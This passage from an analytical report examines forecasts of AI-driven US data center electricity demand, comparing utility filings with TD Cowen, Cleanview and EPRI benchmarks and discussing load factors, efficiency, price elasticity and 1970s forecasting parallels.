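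Chip orders cover only the next few years. After that, the planner has to forecast chip sales, which depend on the same hopes for AI that drive the developers' requests. The ceiling also applies only to AI. Ordinary servers add load too, so AI chips may account for only part of a data center forecast.

### Are the utilities' 90 GW too many?

The utilities' 2025 filings contained about 90 GW of data center growth by 2030. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this total was probably about 25 GW too high, based mainly on two benchmarks. The investment bank TD Cowen had used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030, and Cleanview, a company that tracks construction, listed about 60 GW of data centers scheduled to open before 2029. Several other market analysts also expected well under 90 GW. Relative to TD Cowen's 65 GW, the utilities' total was 38 percent too high. Removing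 the extra 25 GW would cut the expected growth in national peak demand from 166 to 141 GW.

The benchmarks also have weaknesses. TD Cowen published its projection in May 2024, about a year and a half before the comparison, and the outlook for AI changed a great deal in that time. Cleanview may not track every project, and its list stops before 2029. Some of the other analysts used utilities' published data, so their estimates are not fully independent. Analysts also don't always say whether they are forecasting the size of the data centers in service or the power those data centers will draw.

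The utilities' total also has gaps. PacifiCorp, for example, leaves out new data centers that it expects to bring their own power. Wilson and colleagues also warned that PJM was considering adjustments that could add as much as 27 GW to its forecast for 2030, the largest upward revision they anticipated, but PJM lowered that forecast in January 2026.

The energy forecast looks less reliable than the peak forecast. Dividing the energy growth in the filings by the peak growth implies a load factor of 96 percent for new load. Dominion reported 82 percent for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. Some utilities may be assuming that data centers run at full power all year, which Wilson and colleagues call unrealistic. Electric heating and overnight car charging may account for part of the high load factor.

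The newest national scenarios come from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. EPRI built low, medium and high scenarios from state-level data on operating sites, construction and announced plans. The 2030 range is 60 percent higher than in its previous scenarios.

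Converting these percentages into load allows a comparison with the utilities' 90 GW. Berkeley Lab's figures for 2024 imply that everything other than data centers used about 3,900 TWh. If that amount stays constant, data centers would use about 390 TWh in EPRI's low scenario and 800 TWh in its high one, compared with 192 TWh in 2024. At Dominion's load factor of 82 percent, the growth from 2024 would be between 27 and 85 GW.

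The utilities' 90 GW is slightly above EPRI's high scenario, even though the EPRI figure includes an extra year of growth. TD Cowen's 65 GW is in the upper half of EPRI's range. EPRI gives no probabilities, so demand could exceed its high scenario. EPRI's large revision is also a reason for caution about older benchmarks. The comparison supports Grid Strategies' view that the utilities' total is more likely too high than too low, but the 25 GW gap between the utilities' figure and TD Cowen's is only one plausible estimate of the excess.

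### Forecasting from AI use

Chip supply shows how much electricity AI could use. Whether companies will keep buying chips depends on how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. A forecaster can break that use into four factors:

electricity use = users × tasks per user × computing per task × energy per unit of computing

Training new models needs a separate term, because companies spend that electricity before any customer asks a question.

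The number of AI users can be a poor guide to electricity demand, although it attracts the most attention. Suppose a billion people each ask an AI ten questions a day, and each answer takes half a watt-hour. They would use about 1.8 TWh a year, 1 percent of what US data centers used in 2024. Now suppose that 5 percent of those people also give an AI agent one long job a day, such as writing and testing a program, and that each job takes a kilowatt-hour. Those jobs would use another 18 TWh a year, making total use eleven times as high with the same number of users. These amounts are illustrative, but they show why forecasters need to know what people do with AI as well as how many use it.

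The efficiency assumption has an equally large effect. Suppose AI uses 100 TWh today and the amount of computing doubles every year. The forecaster has to assume how quickly the computing done per kilowatt-hour will improve:

| Yearly improvement in computing per kilowatt-hour | Growth in electricity use per year | Use after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 21% | 216 TWh |
| 50% | 33% | 316 TWh |

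Both assumptions describe very rapid progress, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which to use, yet the second forecast is 46 percent higher than the first. Forecasts of electricity demand from ordinary data centers had the same problem, but AI's growth and efficiency both change faster, so the error builds up sooner.

Falling prices for AI services can lead a forecaster to overestimate efficiency gains. If the price of a typical task drops by 90 percent, part of the drop may come from cheaper chips or lower profit margins, which save no electricity. If the task needs half as much computing, and chips do 50 percent more computing per kilowatt-hour, electricity per task falls by 67 percent. A forecaster who assumed a 90 percent fall would underestimate electricity per task by 70 percent.

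### Does cheaper AI use less electricity?

Making each task more efficient lowers electricity use only if people don't respond by running many more tasks. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI. If the price of a task and the electricity it needs both fall by half, the results are:

| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Total electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
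| −1.0 | doubles | no change |
| −1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The history of data centers fits more than one row of the table. In the 2010s, computing grew about as fast as the energy used per unit of computing fell, so electricity use stayed flat, as it would at an elasticity of −1. Since 2017, computing has grown faster than efficiency. That could mean that demand for AI is very sensitive to price, but demand may also have grown because the models became more useful. Forecasters in the early 1970s had similar trouble separating the effects of incomes and prices. Comparing states helped them, but nobody has found an equally good comparison for AI.

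If cheap computing drives the growth, electricity use will keep rising as long as AI gets cheaper and people find new work for it. If better models drive it, growth could slow once the models stop improving or most people already use them for everything they want.

For the next few years, elasticity may matter less than the supply of chips. As long as operators keep every available chip busy, halving the computing needed per task frees half the chips for other tasks, and the load on the grid hardly changes. The first signs of weak demand would be idle chips and canceled orders.

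### Is this the 1970s again?

The 2020s most resemble the years before 1973 in how forecasters behaved. Before 1973, they kept raising forecasts that had proved too low, and US utilities and grid operators did the same in the 2020s after missing the start of the data center boom. In both periods, planners responded to one large error just before making decades-long commitments.

Falling forecasts would be another parallel. Utilities cut their growth projections eight years in a row after 1977. In 2026, PJM lowered its near-term forecast and its utilities lowered their large load forecasts. But stricter rules caused some of these cuts, and one round of cuts is much weaker evidence that forecasts were too high than eight rounds.

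Utilities in the 1970s mostly made forecasts by extending the trend in total demand, while today's forecasts include particular buildings that analysts can look for. In late 2025, Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of a gigawatt or more scheduled to open in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW. Nearly all had initial permits, and about half had begun construction. This is better evidence than a trend line, but the other half had not begun construction with roughly two years or less until their planned opening.

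Higher electricity prices, which slowed demand in the 1970s, are less likely to end this boom. A one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $30 billion by the Maryland office's estimate, or $5 billion a year over six years before interest. At a load factor of 82 percent and a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $430 million a year, so doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by only about 8 percent. Households and factories would respond much more to such an increase, so a forecast that is right about data centers could still be too high for the whole system.

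Growth in data center demand depends more on investors' confidence than on the price of power. In the 1970s, electricity demand slowed as millions of customers decided to use less than expected, which gave forecasters several years to notice. A handful of technology companies and their lenders now control much of the expected growth, and they could postpone tens of gigawatts of it within a few months.
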